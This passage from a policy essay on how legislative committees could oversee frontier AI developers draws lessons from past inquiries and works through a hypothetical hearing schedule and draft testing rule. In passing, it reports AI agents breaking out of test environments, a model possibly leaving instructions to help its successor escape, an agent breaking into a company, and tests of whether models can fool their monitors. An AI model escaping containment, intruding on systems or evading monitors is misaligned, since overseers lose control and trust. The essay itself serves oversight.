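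The best-supported lesson is to obtain documents before questioning executives. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court observed that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete", and Facebook's 2021 letter to two senators was a good example of this. Levin and Bean write that in a thorough investigation, staff usually research the subject, ask for briefings, collect documents and interview people before a hearing. Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn's two-year inquiry into the causes of the 2008 financial crisis used joint document requests and produced four hearings and a 639-page report, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

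In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had broken out of test environments, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The letters contained 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the Democrats, as the minority party, could not issue a subpoena or call a hearing. They therefore had to skip the documents stage. The same members will be in the majority from January.

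Companies can reasonably object that committees leak. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), tells clients to assume that Congress will publish anything they hand over, and warns that committees do not consider themselves bound by lawyer-client confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues say that details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade them. A committee can address these concerns by sending staff to read the most sensitive papers on the company's premises and publishing a summary. It has no similar remedy for delay, and Elise Bean, who was Levin's chief counsel, told a House committee that enforcing subpoenas through the courts was slow and unpredictable (Bean, 2021).

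Finally, legislators should give a body the power to revise the rule. Britain's embryo authority could judge each new project under the 1990 Act, while the EU's 2001 rules on GM organisms had no separate provisions for gene editing for more than a decade after CRISPR. A body that can tighten the rule can also loosen it under pressure from companies or ministers. Legislators can limit this risk by letting the body change the tests and thresholds but not the duty itself. Parliament did much the same when it left licensing decisions to the authority and kept the fourteen-day limit in the Act.

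### Where frontier AI is different

The pace of AI development makes it harder to gather documents before holding hearings. An investigation as long as Levin and Coburn's, which took two years, would span several generations of models, so a company might replace a model before the committee finished reading about it. A standing request would help. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they note that the best models may soon score too high for the benchmarks to be useful in comparing them.

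The generality of AI models makes it harder to find a question that law can answer. Warnock's limit worked because it applied to one activity, keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory. A general-purpose model has no single use. Legislators can avoid this problem by regulating what the developer does instead of everything the model can do. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by a short list of "privileged tasks" that a statute could use, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems.

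Much of the evidence about frontier AI is held inside a few firms, which weakens the case for relying on a regulator to revise the rules. Embryologists published their work, so the British authority could learn from scientists outside the laboratories it licensed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found it unclear whether companies assess the systems they use internally in the same way as those they release. Without its own right of access, an AI regulator might depend on the companies to learn that its tests were out of date. However, the small number of firms makes it easier to follow the lesson about requesting documents, because four or five requests would cover most of the evidence.

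Reporting duties are weaker when a technology crosses borders. European officials could require labels on imported GM food, but a British law cannot easily reach a model that a Californian company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is also an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers such use. Borders limit Congress the least because several leading developers are American, but a reporting duty it imposed would not cover Chinese companies operating in China.

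People inside the AI companies have warned of catastrophe, which has no close parallel in the earlier cases, where embryologists and carmakers mostly promised benefits. If the warnings are right, a committee has good reason to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe, and the lesson about taking evidence from a wider range of people is weaker. But a warning can also serve the company, as when Altman's in 2023 came with a proposal for a licence. Nor does a warning settle who should have the power to stop a model, so committees still need to hear from people who do not work in AI.

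### Who advises the committee

Even a committee that gets the documents needs someone who can spot what is missing from them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. It produced about 750 assessments and other papers, and by 1995 had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Many readers found its reports balanced and authoritative. Critics said the reports came too late for the legislative timetable, some were biased, and other agencies could do the work.

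Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed its statute. In October 2026 five House members, including Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, introduced a bill to rebuild it as a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that OTA was too slow. The bill sets no budget, and the most recent request to fund a revived OTA was $6 million. The new office could take on scientists from industry for up to a year. When it worked on frontier AI, some of these scientists would probably come from the companies under investigation, which would bring back Bartlett's problem. Earlier bills of this kind failed, and this one lapses in January unless Congress passes it first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand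 is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that getting members to use such an office is harder than setting it up.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a science and technology team since 2019. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Its full assessments take longer. It began one on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. GAO's most useful power here is its access to federal agencies' records, which could let it check what the government's AI testers have found.

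Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings that outside experts review, and it makes no recommendations. Its briefings help members choose what to ask, but the office does not test models.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test AI models, but both work for the government of the day and have largely depended on companies' consent. A committee can question an institute's director but cannot direct the institute's work, and a minister may not want the institute to contradict official policy. Committees would therefore do best to have their own advisers read the documents and draft the questions, and to call the institutes as witnesses.

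### A worked inquiry

Suppose a House subcommittee with eight members wants to know whether the law should require independent testing before a company uses a new model internally. The details that follow are invented. On 1 February 2027 it publishes these terms of reference:

1. How do companies test a new frontier model before their staff use it for research, coding or security work?
2. What has gone wrong during such testing or use since January 2026?
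3. Should the law require an independent test first, or keep some models out of use altogether?
4. If it should require a test, who should carry it out, pay for it and have the power to stop the model's use?

The first two questions follow the advice in *Six Avenues for Legislative Oversight* (2026), from the Levin Center at Wayne State University, to start with open-ended factual questions rather than a hypothesis to prove. Question 2 mentions testing because a rule that only required a test before use would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

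The same day the subcommittee asks four developers for documents by 1 March. Several of the requests are adapted from the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose:

- the date when staff first used each new model, and the dates when its safety tests ended
- the results of attempts to make the model fool its monitors, including the attempts that succeeded
- how long models worked without human steering, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviewed
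- full incident reports, without redactions
- the names of those who approved internal use, and any occasion when they overruled the safety staff

On 8 March the members vote on subpoenas for anything missing. Staff then interview the witnesses privately, put the same questions and documents to several of them, and write a chronology that separates agreed facts from disputed ones. The sessions follow in April:

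| Session | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April: what happens now | Two former employees of different developers, an outside evaluator, a researcher on monitoring | The security chief of a company that an AI agent broke into, an insurer, a union official, a Californian official who handles SB 53 reports |
| 20 April: the companies | The people who approved internal use at four developers, one of which publishes its models' weights | The chief executives of the same four |
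| 27 April: the remedy | Two testing organisations, a vehicle safety regulator, a lawyer who opposes compulsory tests | The head of the Commerce Department's AI center, a more senior Commerce official, a GAO technologist, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute |

Companies supply eight of the 24 witnesses, about twice their usual share in Congress, because they hold most of the evidence.

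In her testimony, Bean proposed replacing the five-minute limit on each member's questions. Each party would get at least 15 minutes with a panel, and members would then take ten-minute turns. With eight members, two would use the opening blocks and six would take turns, for 90 minutes of questions instead of the 40 allowed under the five-minute rule. With ten minutes of opening statements, each panel would last 100 minutes. The six panels would take ten hours, about as long as Congress spent with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, but each member would have time to follow up on an evasive answer.

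Suppose a company has told the public that it tests every model before internal use, but its documents show that staff started using a model on training code on 3 March 2026 and that the safety tests ended on 19 March. At a hearing, a member asks the person who approved the model why staff started using it 16 days before the safety tests ended, and later asks the chief executive who knew. Without the two dates, the member could only have asked whether the company took safety seriously.

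If the documents show such gaps at more than one company, the draft recommendation might read:

*A developer may not use a new frontier model for research, coding or security work on its own systems until an independent tester has examined it in an isolated environment and reported to the regulator. The regulator then has 14 days to object. It chooses the tester and charges the developer, and it may revise the tests and the definition of a new model. Only Congress may remove the duty.*

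Companies will object that they update models constantly and that a two-week wait for each version would cripple their research. The regulator therefore needs the power to define what counts as a new model, so that it can exempt minor updates. Companies will also object that outside testers make theft more likely, which is a reason to test on company premises. If the documents show that all four companies already finish their tests before use, the subcommittee should recommend a reporting duty instead of the wait, because it will have found no failure that justifies the delay.

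The subcommittee publishes its report on 1 June and sets a follow-up hearing for 1 December 2027. Before that hearing, it asks the four companies for the same dates for every model they have started using since April. It also asks officials whether they have kept their promises.

### Reversing the witnesses

If the same witnesses appeared in the opposite order, officials would testify first, chief executives would testify before the people who approved the models, and former employees would come last. The first news reports would then carry the government's account of its own system. The person who approved the model would not yet have explained the 16 days when the chief executive was asked about them, so the chief executive could promise to look into it. POGO's guide for congressional staff, *Do's and Don'ts of an Oversight Hearing*, usually recommends instead that staff start with the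 most newsworthy witnesses and make officials and companies respond to them.

Testifying after the companies, however, would let the former employees correct them, which they had no chance to do at Byrne's October session. The companies would also have to give their account before knowing what the former employees would say. Knowingly making a materially false statement to Congress can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath, so a contradiction could have legal consequences. But ending with accusations that nobody could answer would be unfair, and POGO advises that officials and companies that testify first should stay to respond.

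The order of witnesses matters less here than it did in London because the members already have the documents. A committee without them should hear the former employees first, or it will not know what to ask. If a committee has the documents and suspects that executives will contradict them, it has a good reason to question the executives first.
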